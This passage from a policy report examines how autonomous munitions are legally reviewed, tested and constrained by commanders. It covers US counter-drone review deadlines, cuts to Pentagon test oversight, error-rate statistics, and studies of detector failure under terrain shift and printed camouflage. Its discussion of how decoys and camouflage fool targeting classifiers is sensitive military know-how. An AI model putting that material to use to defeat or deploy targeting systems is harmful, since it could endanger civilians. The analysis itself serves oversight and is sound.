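Completed reviews are made public even less often. No treaty requires a state to publish its findings, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) says that reviews inevitably involve classified information about how weapons perform. The United States has been more open than most. An American military lawyer told an expert meeting in 2001 that most of its review reports were unclassified and the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. A review of a new autonomous weapon is unlikely to be unclassified, because it would describe the conditions in which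 the classifier fails, which an enemy would want to create.

### Sweden, the United States and the United Kingdom

In Sweden, a government-appointed committee reviews new weapons. As Lawand and colleagues described it in 2006, the committee's permanent members included weapons researchers, medical staff and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry, so people from outside the defence ministry took part in every decision. The committee can open a case on its own initiative. If a weapon fails the review, the committee must urge the office that submitted it to change the design, consider an alternative or limit how the forces use it. The office can appeal to the government.

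In the United States, the Judge Advocate General, the senior lawyer of the service buying the weapon, is responsible for the review. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have one. They generally consult one another and the Pentagon's General Counsel so that the services do not reach different conclusions about the same weapon. In 2006, the Navy's rules required a review before any weapon entered service. Responsibilities may change, because the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* ordered a study of how the department divides its legal work, including the work of the Judge Advocates General.

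Serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out Britain's legal reviews of weapons, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The centre also writes the forces' doctrine, so its lawyers are likely to learn early how commanders intend to use a weapon. They review equipment bought from an ally even if the ally has already reviewed it, and they try to take account of how the law is likely to develop.

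The Swedish arrangement has the clearest advantage for the example munition, because a weapons researcher on the committee might ask about harvesters before a lawyer thinks of it. British and American reviewers can consult such people, but they have to realise that they need to. Military lawyers' careers also depend on the forces whose weapons they review. Many are independent-minded, but rejecting an expensive weapon takes more courage than approving it.

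### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone weapons to American forces faster. Lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information", according to the department's press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services must share completed reviews with one another. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review, ExecutiveGov reports.

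The memorandum applies to a gun that picks out drones by itself to defend a base, but not to the example munition, which hunts tanks. If an operator supervises the gun, Directive 3000.09 usually exempts it from senior review, which makes the lawyer's examination more important.

There is a strong case for quick legal review. In January, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warned about how the department was protecting its sites against drones. Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* reports the inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed. People on an undefended base can die while a review is delayed. Many counter-drone weapons are also jammers or guns of a familiar kind, and a lawyer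 who has a colleague's review of the same model may need only a day or two.

If the ten days are calendar days, they include six to eight working days, which is enough time to read a file but seldom enough to order a field trial and wait for the results. The effect of the deadline therefore depends on who decides when the "necessary information" has arrived. If the reviewer can insist on test results from surroundings like those of the base, the ten days do not begin until those results arrive. If the program office decides, the reviewer may have to give an opinion on whatever the office sent. The published accounts do not make clear who decides, but the department could settle the question with a fixed list of required test results.

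Other parts of the memorandum pressure officials to approve. They must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's effort against drones. The accounts don't mention a similar requirement for approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

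Sharing reviews saves time, but a review is reliable only if its assumptions about where the weapon will be used are correct. Suppose a gun's software mistakes one in 200 light aircraft for a drone. At a desert base that ten such aircraft pass each month, it will make that mistake about once every 20 months. Beside a busy flying club, where 500 pass each month, it will make the mistake two or three times a month. A lawyer could reasonably approve the gun for the desert base but would have to require much stronger safeguards beside the flying club, such as a person who confirms every shot.

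The lighter treatment of sensors carries a similar risk. A camera that only alerts a guard needs little legal attention. If the same camera identifies targets for an automatic gun, it serves the same function as the example munition's classifier. The Netherlands and Switzerland have argued that a review of a missile must take its targeting sensor into account. A program office should not be able to avoid that examination by buying the camera separately.

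Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the correction removed a line saying a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a legal review before fielding, and that completed reviews will now go to the General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. That adviser belongs to the body responsible for getting the weapons out quickly.

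### Whether good reviews are enough

Some governments believe that careful national reviews can keep autonomous weapons within the law. Israel told the Geneva talks in 2016 that reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. In 2022 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States jointly proposed good practices for states, including for their legal reviews. Supporters argue that humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, and that a reviewer can apply this rule to a particular weapon using its test results. The seven conditions for the example munition are indeed more precise than anything diplomats are likely to agree on.

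The ICRC has promoted reviews for decades but also wants new treaty limits. In a paper for the 2016 talks, the campaign group Article 36 (2016) raised doubts about making better national reviews the main response to autonomous weapons.

One objection is that each state reviews its own weapons. SIPRI (2015) describes reviews as national procedures "beyond any kind of international oversight", with no established standards. Defenders can answer that states apply most of the law of war to themselves, and that a committee like Sweden's brings in people with less stake in the result. But such a committee helps only in countries that choose to have one, and other governments can still appoint a compliant lawyer or no lawyer at all.

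Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell the difference. Defenders reply that a state can publish its procedure without publishing its findings, and under Article 84 of the protocol other parties can already ask to see it. France has suggested that states also exchange information and define best practices together. None of this would reveal whether anyone tested the example munition near farms. Publishing the test conditions would, but an enemy who read them could hide tanks among harvesters, so even a government that reviewed the weapon properly has a reason to keep them secret.

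Article 36 also sets no penalty for a state that skips the review. The state remains responsible for any unlawful attack that follows, but that gives its officials little reason to look for faults that might delay a weapon. A treaty ban might not solve this problem, since a government that ignores its duty to review weapons might ignore a ban too. But outsiders could at least invoke a ban more easily when they saw the forbidden weapon in use.

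Better procedures would not make reviews fully consistent, because some of the unevenness comes from the law itself. Existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over an attack, or how often a classifier may be wrong. Two honest and competent reviewers could therefore read the same file on the example munition and reach opposite conclusions. The case for new rules is strongest where the law leaves these gaps. Under the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, reviewers in states that joined would have to reject such weapons, which they may approve today.

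A state party would still need reviewers under new rules, because Article 36 obliges it to check each new weapon against every rule that binds the state. A reviewer would need test results from farmland in August to apply the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons to the example munition.

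## Testing what the software will do

To learn how the example munition behaves over farmland in August, evaluators have to fly it, or at least run its software, in those conditions. Missiles have been easier to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how treaty inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can reveal a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Evaluators therefore have to run the software in many situations, record what it does, and estimate from that how it will behave in a war.

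### Specification, simulation and field trials

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The munition's specification might require it never to attack outside its square and to attack only armoured vehicles. Engineers can verify the boundary rule from the code, but not the rule about armoured vehicles, because nobody can write down what every armoured vehicle looks like from every angle, including in dust and poor light. The specification may also be wrong. If it doesn't exclude armoured ambulances, a munition that follows it perfectly will attack them. Validation means checking that the system suits its real purpose.

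In a simulator, evaluators can fly the munition 10,000 times overnight and include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a school bus beside a tank. But the result depends on how the simulator draws the world. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes software trained on pictures from two simulators to recognise military vehicles in radar images. The software scored 80.58 per cent after training on one simulator's pictures and 86.35 per cent after training on the other's. Combining them added about 1.6 points. The software then recognised a bulldozer 99 per cent of the time but mistook 20.4 per cent of T-72 tanks for T-62s, which would not matter for a munition that attacks any tank. The choice of simulator matters for testing as well as training, because both rely on the simulated pictures resembling real ones. If that choice can move a score by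 almost six points, evaluators can conclude little from a simulated error rate of 1 per cent until field trials confirm it.

In a field trial, evaluators can remove the warhead, fly the munition over real vehicles and record when it would have dived. This tests the parts together, which matters because a classifier that does well on sharp photographs may do worse when the engine shakes the camera. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component may not match its performance in operations.

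The trials also need an opponent. Some of the army's own engineers can play the enemy by trying to fool the munition, studying the results and trying again. A fixed set of ten decoys is a much weaker test, because a real enemy would keep whichever decoy worked and improve it.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of testers

Section 3 of the Pentagon's directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. These requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and whether or not its central test office oversees the weapon. The weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Testers must also attack its software as hackers would, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Later changes need further testing.

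The most difficult requirement is "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The US Department of Defense does not define the phrase in the directive, but engineers generally use it for behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts interact. Suppose the example munition turns back whenever it reaches the edge of its square, and also turns towards anything that might be a tank. If a tank is parked just outside the square, the munition may fly back and forth at the edge for the whole half hour, then come down beside a road there, even though each function has worked as specified.

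Evaluators can't write a test for a particular surprise in advance, but they can search for surprises by randomly varying the terrain, traffic, weather and faults in a simulator and examining every flight that ends unusually. They then have to reproduce the worst cases in the field. If a test report lists only scenarios from the original plan, and the software passed them all, that is a sign that nobody did this search.

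The directive does not specify a number of trials. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the earlier tests, done while engineers are still changing the design. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's developmental testers, says that the methods and tools are "still emerging".

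### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition makes *n* trial attacks without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Evaluators usually want the highest *p* that would still produce an error-free run one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

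| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Cost if each trial uses up a $50,000 munition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 per cent | $1.5 million |
| 300 | About 1 per cent | $15 million |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000 | $150 million |

A munition that attacked the wrong thing 1 per cent of the time would have a slightly less than 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. Evaluators who see 300 clean trials can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Ten perfect hits on a demonstration day are much weaker evidence, since a munition that is wrong in one attack in ten would manage that about a third of the time.

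After one wrong attack, evaluators need about 473 trials in all to show an error rate below 1 per cent. A program office may prefer to fix the software and restart the trials, which is reasonable once. But if it puts 20 versions through 300 trials each, and every version has a true error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes without an error is 63 per cent. An auditor should ask how many versions failed before the one in the report.

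Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a trial. If the munition made 300 clean flights but passed over only 12 harvesters, it has had 12 trials with harvesters. Twelve clean trials rule out only error rates above about 22 per cent.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. The same software usually produces the same result from nearly identical images, so a hundred passes over one harvester on one morning may provide little more evidence than one pass. For trials in equal groups, statisticians estimate the number of independent trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the size of each group and *r* is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. If evaluators make 30 flights over each of ten farms and *r* is 0.5, their 300 flights count as about 19 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 1 per cent to about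 15 per cent.

Most importantly, the bound describes the munition only in conditions like those of the trials. Suppose an army makes nine attacks in ten over grassland, where 300 good trials put the error rate below 1 per cent, and the tenth over farmland, where nobody has tested. The munition might be wrong every time over farmland. All the evaluators can say about the overall rate is that it is below about 11 per cent. More flights over grassland would hardly lower that figure, whereas 30 clean trials over farmland would bring it below 2 per cent. (The commander's choice of area also changes the share of wrong attacks, because some areas hold more harvesters than others.)

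### Unfamiliar ground, angles and weather

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. It can make a model that did well in testing perform badly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell 40 models of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the scenes it had trained on, but 22.8 per cent of the time on images from a factory, a town and a wood that were not in its training data.

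Shaya found much of the cause by blanking out the vehicles. A network given only the background still scored 75.6 per cent on the familiar scenes, where guessing would score 2.5 per cent. It had learned which vehicles stood on which ground. This led to errors in the new scenes, where a network given only the vehicles did better, at 30.8 per cent. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

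The example munition would probably lose less accuracy, because separating armoured vehicles from everything else is easier than separating 40 kinds of cars, vans and lorries. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports a simulated test of ten vehicle types in which the software's accuracy fell by only about 3.67 per cent when the ground surface changed. Training on several surfaces made its accuracy steadier. But evaluators should not assume that their own munition's loss will be small. They can copy Shaya's check by cutting the tanks out of the test pictures. If the classifier still reports tanks, it has learned to recognise the ground in its training pictures.

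The munition also sees a vehicle from a steeper angle as it dives. Shaya's network was right 57 per cent of the time on average when it had trained 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. When most vehicle types had training pictures from the test angle and a few did not, the network usually misidentified those few as types that did, and recognised them even less often than when no type had such pictures. An army that photographs its tanks from directly above but its harvesters from the roadside may be training the munition to mistake a harvester for a tank at the end of the dive.

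Ministries that use public software face an even larger gap. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. The best had an average precision close to 30 per cent, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. The study does not separate the effects of weather, unfamiliar vehicles and small targets, but its results support its conclusion that military detectors still need military training data.

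A munition could in principle detect that its surroundings have changed and abort its attack. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares three tools for detecting such changes and considers how long they take. If an alarm came after ten minutes, a third of the example munition's flight would be over, and the munition might already have attacked.

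### Deception

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printed patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats against software that detects boats in camera images. When the attacker knew all or part of the software, the detectors missed the boat in 18 to 29 per cent of images in most tests, though one detector of a different design missed it in 5 to 8 per cent. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points at the most severe setting, but rough sea made little difference.

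These rates come from only 33 to 37 images each. Six misses out of 33 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 34 per cent. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that the detector missed the vehicle in every physical sample, but the researchers tested few samples, using a projector and a 3D-printed model car. Both experiments show that deception can work, but they don't show how often it would work in a battle.

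These tests also measure only one kind of mistake, in which a detector overlooks something it should see. The boat patterns never made a detector take a hostile boat for a harmless one. When a detector misses a hidden tank, the army loses a chance to attack. The opposite mistake, in which the munition takes something harmless for a tank, is more dangerous to people nearby. Evaluators therefore need separate trials with decoys, and must count what is close to each decoy when the munition dives. The directive's definition of "failure" includes decoys and other enemy countermeasures, so a weapon that mistakes a decoy for a target has failed even if every part worked.

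### Many drones at once

Trials of one munition do not show what 20 will do together. If each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a particular harvester, and they classify it independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 18 per cent. If they share target reports, one mistake can send several to the same field. A burning wreck can also change what the sensors on later arrivals detect. Twenty munitions form 190 pairs, and evaluators cannot stage every way even two munitions might interfere with each other.

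*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) offers a useful design for such trials. In the study, teams of simulated drones controlled by large language models defended an area against intruders. The researchers then repeated the episodes with one bird and two civilian drones added, all of which approached as an intruder would. Everything else started as before, so any difference came from these additions. Five teams each played five episodes, and the researchers later ran the test again with the real intruders disguised as birds.

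Evaluators could use the same method with munitions, adding one harvester or one friendly vehicle at a time. They would need many more than 25 runs to find rare mistakes. Even if all 25 runs passed without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 11 per cent per run, and it would apply only to a simulated swarm.

### How many errors are acceptable

Evaluators can estimate an error rate, but somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. The directive asks for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, not the lowest possible level, which an army could reach "by never engaging targets".

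A classifier gives each object a score, and engineers set the threshold score above which the munition attacks. At a low threshold, the munition might attack 90 of 100 tanks and 5 of 100 harvesters. At a higher one, it might attack 60 tanks and one harvester. A commander facing an armoured offensive could sensibly prefer the low threshold, but farmers would be safer with the higher one. The test report should show the results at several thresholds, so that the people who approve the weapon can review this choice, which an engineer may already have made.

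At the Pentagon, the director of operational testing judges whether the tests give "sufficient confidence" and the senior reviewers decide whether to approve, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for either decision. The September memorandum on counter-drone weapons is equally vague. It tells officials to use interim or conditional approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk", The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports.

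Officials could set a limit on the rate of wrong attacks for each weapon, working backwards from the harm they would accept. They should do so before the trials begin, because a program office that chooses the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that its weapon has met. The limit should vary between weapons, since hitting a bus is worse than hitting an empty lorry, and the directive itself ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences. If the army expects to make 2,000 attacks with the example munition and would tolerate two wrong ones, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Showing that the weapon meets it takes about 3,000 trials without an error, which is more than the number of attacks the army expects to make in the war. Officials will then have to pay for reusable test munitions, restrict the weapon to places where mistakes do less harm, or admit that they are accepting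 a risk they have not measured.

Many people would accept a munition that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The directive does not require that comparison. To make it, an army would have to test crews and the classifier on the same scenes, with the same picture quality and time to decide, rather than rely on memory or a general belief that tired soldiers make mistakes. The fair comparison is usually with a crew watching a video link, who can wait, look again or ask someone, rather than with one person pressing a button in response to a single blurred image. If crews were wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the software in 0.5 per cent, evaluators would need roughly 4,700 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

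A lower error rate may still lead to more wrong attacks. If the software makes half as many mistakes per attack but lets the army attack three times as often, the number of wrong attacks rises by half. Every munition with the same classifier can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas people make different mistakes from one another.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees the armed services' trials of new weapons and reports to Congress. Congress put it in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

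On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and one senior leader. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to the order as reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), though a defence official gave DefenseScoop a count of 82 civilians.

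Some posts have come back, but unevenly across units. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026. The space and strategic warfare unit fell from 14 posts to 3 and rose back to 9, while the land warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and rose back only to 5.

The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They also said they had to assess weapons outside their field, and named electronic warfare as a gap. That gap is serious for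 the example munition, because jamming can move its search area and somebody has to notice if the trial plan leaves jamming out. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The argument for the cuts is that slow testing also leads to deaths. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but created a danger of hidden faults. It identified no confirmed case of such a fault reaching troops, but an office with fewer specialists is also less likely to confirm one. KJZZ reports that six of ten officials in the October audit of AI projects said their own teams had identified risks in operational use. Outsiders can check less than before because the office removed its annual reports from public view in August 2026. An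 official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports.

The services must still test every autonomous weapon, because the directive's requirements do not depend on central oversight. Without that oversight, though, the service that wants the weapon also judges its tests. The Pentagon is moving further in that direction with Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026 to prepare a command for autonomous warfare. Its leaders wrote in October that systems will grow based on competitions, exercises and "combat performance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, and exercises with real units can expose faults that a test range would miss. But a classifier's mistakes in combat harm people, and units have little reason to record them.

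National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would give such a command its own "operational test authority". Congress could limit the conflict of interest by requiring the director's office to approve the command's test plans, as the office already does for the largest programs. The office has five posts for land warfare, so it would need more people to read the plans.

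## Limits set by commanders before launch

Once the example munition has passed its tests, a commander has to decide where and when to launch it. The orders begin with political leaders and become more specific at each level. The orders that reach the launch crew should specify one square of land and one half-hour period.

### From the president to the launch crew

In the United States, the president, the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders regulate the use of force through rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of American targeting doctrine, makes every targeting decision subject to these rules. Standing rules cover operations abroad, and a commander who needs more authority for a mission can request supplementary rules.

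For the example munition, the president might allow attacks on enemy forces inside one country but not across its eastern border. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' units in the operation, might then allow weapons that select their own targets only against vehicles, and only with a brigade commander's approval. The brigade commander would pick the square, the hour and the number of munitions. A captain in the launch battery would compare the munition's settings with the order before the crew launched it.

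Each commander can normally tighten the limits set by their superiors but not loosen them. Anyone checking a launch can compare the four orders to find any limit left out of a lower-level order. If the president's order mentions the eastern border and the captain's does not, the crew may program the weapon with a square that crosses it.

Delegation also weakens these limits, but less visibly. Suppose the batteries send the brigade commander 40 requests a night. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than three hours, so the commander may instead approve the whole district for a week. That single approval replaces the nightly decisions, and the commander gives it before anyone knows what traffic there will be. An order that delegates approval should state the lowest rank that may give it, how long it lasts and whether the officer giving it may delegate that power further.

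### Target lists and the targeting cycle

American military staffs choose targets in a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, and analysts study possible targets. Planners then match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Next, the commander assigns forces, the units attack, and the staff assesses the results.

During the second phase, a board or similar body validates each target by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if a headquarters has limited how units may attack them, for example by ruling out cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

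These lists suit bridges and fuel depots better than moving tanks. If a tank appears during a battle, the staff handle it in six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, they check that tank against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, and estimate the danger to civilians.

The example munition finds, fixes, tracks and engages a vehicle by itself, and nobody makes the check between those steps. The brigade's staff therefore have to make it before launch, for every vehicle the munition might attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already expected that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons might complete all the steps, but such an aircraft usually has a pilot, on board or on the ground, who can still make the check.

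Staff can mark the places on the no-strike list as forbidden zones on the munition's map. This works for hospitals but not for ambulances, which move. A map loaded on Monday will also have no zone around a field hospital that opens on Wednesday, even if staff add the hospital to the list within the hour. The map file's date will show that it was loaded before the hospital was listed.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander throughout. The lawyer must be immediately available, and the Joint Chiefs want commanders at every level to consult one, but the commander makes the decision. The weapon's legal review took place months earlier, so this lawyer has to work out whether the planned launch meets the conditions set in that review. Legal advice about attacking enemy armour in an area is of little use if nobody has told the lawyer how many civilian vehicles are also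 there.

Commanders can also ask intelligence agencies to vet a target that someone might have misidentified. This step is optional, and a commander still has the authority to attack if the agencies have doubts.

### Five limits on the weapon

The brigade commander can limit the munition itself in five ways, if the maker has built a control for each. The example munition has no radio, so the last row describes a version with one.

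| Limit | Setting | Where it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armoured vehicles | An order to spare ambulances has no effect if the software has no separate class for them | The order names a class that is not on the software's menu |
| Area | A square of 100 square kilometres | Jamming shifts the munition's estimate of its position | Wreckage lies outside the square |
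| Duration | 30 minutes | A late launch moves the search into busier traffic | The launch log gives a later time than the order |
| Number of attacks | One for each munition launched | Another unit launches into the same square | Two units' logs show the same square and hour |
| Lost radio link | Come down, fly home, wait or carry on | The maker's default setting replaces the commander's choice | The setting in the log differs from the order |

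The hardest setting to choose is what the munition does when it loses its radio link. If it comes down whenever the link fails, an enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat it. If it carries on, the operator can no longer supervise it, so the launch has to be acceptable without supervision. A commander should therefore choose "carry on" only if they would launch a version without a radio into the same area.

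### Why the same software can be right or wrong

Suppose the munition's software detects 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. At midday the square contains 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones. The software flags 9 of the armoured vehicles and 4 of the civilian ones, so 4 of its 13 targets, or 31 per cent, are civilian. This share is much higher than the 2 per cent error rate in the test report because the square contains 20 times as many civilian vehicles as armoured ones.

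If *A* is the number of armoured vehicles and *C* the number of civilian ones, the share of wrong targets is 0.02*C* / (0.02*C* + 0.9*A*).

| Situation | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 10 | 200 | 9 | 4 | 31 per cent |
| Before dawn | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.4 | 4 per cent |
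| Midday, after eight tanks have left | 2 | 200 | 1.8 | 4 | 69 per cent |
| Midday, with software that makes half as many mistakes | 10 | 200 | 9 | 2 | 18 per cent |

(A figure of 0.4 means two mistakes in every five such searches.)

The commander can reduce the share of wrong targets from 31 to 4 per cent by waiting for the roads to empty. To achieve the same at midday, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate on civilian vehicles to 0.2 per cent, and evaluators would need about 1,500 trials with such vehicles, all without an error, to confirm that rate. Detecting every armoured vehicle would hardly help, because 4 of 14 targets, or 29 per cent, would still be wrong.

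Searching a smaller area can also help. If all ten tanks are in one quarter of the square and the traffic is evenly spread, searching only that quarter covers 50 civilian vehicles instead of 200, and the share of wrong targets falls to 10 per cent.

Limiting the number of munitions reduces the number of civilian vehicles hit, but not their expected share of the vehicles attacked. Thirteen munitions that each attacked a different flagged vehicle would hit four civilian ones, whereas three munitions would hit about one on average. A successful attack also raises the civilian share for the next one. If the first wave destroys eight of the ten tanks and civilian traffic continues, 69 per cent of the vehicles flagged in a second wave under the same order would be civilian, as the table shows.

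A senior commander could use this arithmetic to set a limit. The Joint Chiefs want the joint force commander to state how much risk is tolerable, clearly enough for officers on the scene to act quickly. They expect the tolerable risk to vary, and a commander may accept more danger to civilians when attacking weapons of mass destruction in a major war than in a small operation. If the order for the example munition allowed at most one wrong target in ten, the brigade could launch only where it expected no more than five civilian vehicles for every armoured one. If there were 45 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, half the targets would be wrong.

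However, the 2 per cent is an average, and it also varies with the mix of vehicles in each place. Suppose the 200 civilian vehicles in the tests included 20 combine harvesters, and the software mistook a fifth of those for tanks and made no other mistakes. If 60 of the 200 civilian vehicles in an area in August are harvesters, the software flags 12 of them as tanks, and 57 per cent of its targets are wrong. A commander therefore needs the error rate for each kind of vehicle and a rough idea of which kinds are in the area.

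### When the information is old

All these figures depend on counts made before the launch. Suppose a scout drone counts 10 armoured and 20 civilian vehicles at five in the morning, and the commander approves a launch expecting 4 per cent of targets to be wrong. Rain delays the launch until half past seven. By then eight of the armoured vehicles have driven off and 200 civilian vehicles are on the roads. The true share of wrong targets is now 69 per cent, although nobody has disobeyed an order and the software works as it did in the tests.

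American doctrine addresses part of this problem. Information about a mobile target's position goes out of date quickly, and if the staff lose track of a target they will probably have to locate it again before attacking. But that procedure concerns the enemy. Intelligence staff look for tanks and may have no reason to count lorries, so the civilian figure is likely to be less reliable than the enemy one. The brigade can ask its civil affairs officers, who advise on protecting civilians, when the market opens and the harvest starts.

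Even a fresh count can mislead, because it covers only one moment. If 20 civilian vehicles are in the square at launch and each takes 15 minutes to cross it, another 40 will enter during a half-hour search. The munition would search among 60, and about 12 per cent of its targets would be wrong, rather than 4 per cent. Cutting the search to ten minutes would reduce the figure to about 7 per cent.

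An order for the munition should therefore state when the last count was made and when the approval expires. If the crew has not launched by the expiry time, someone has to scout the square again. If the order has no expiry time, the crew has to decide whether the count is too old to rely on, and they may not know when anyone last looked.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The 2018 doctrine assumes that people start each attack. The revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 treats this as only the current practice. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If software starts the attack, the commander has to rely much more on limits set beforehand, because a person who is only monitoring may notice a mistake too late.

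The revision also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it provides none. It cautions against depending too much on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

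Asked about the new text, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But the statement gives a commander little guidance. It does not define a critical decision, and launching the example munition might count as one, which would put a human "in the loop" without anyone choosing the target. The claim about selecting and striking targets is clearer, but it would become false if the army fielded the munition. It is true today only if it excludes the Phalanx gun, whose software the Pentagon presumably does not regard as AI.

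More automation could also improve the information that commanders work from. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The revision, which came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, has new material on reducing civilian harm. A map check might catch a school missing from the no-strike list, but it would not detect a bus that enters the square after launch.

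### The Autonomous Warfare Command

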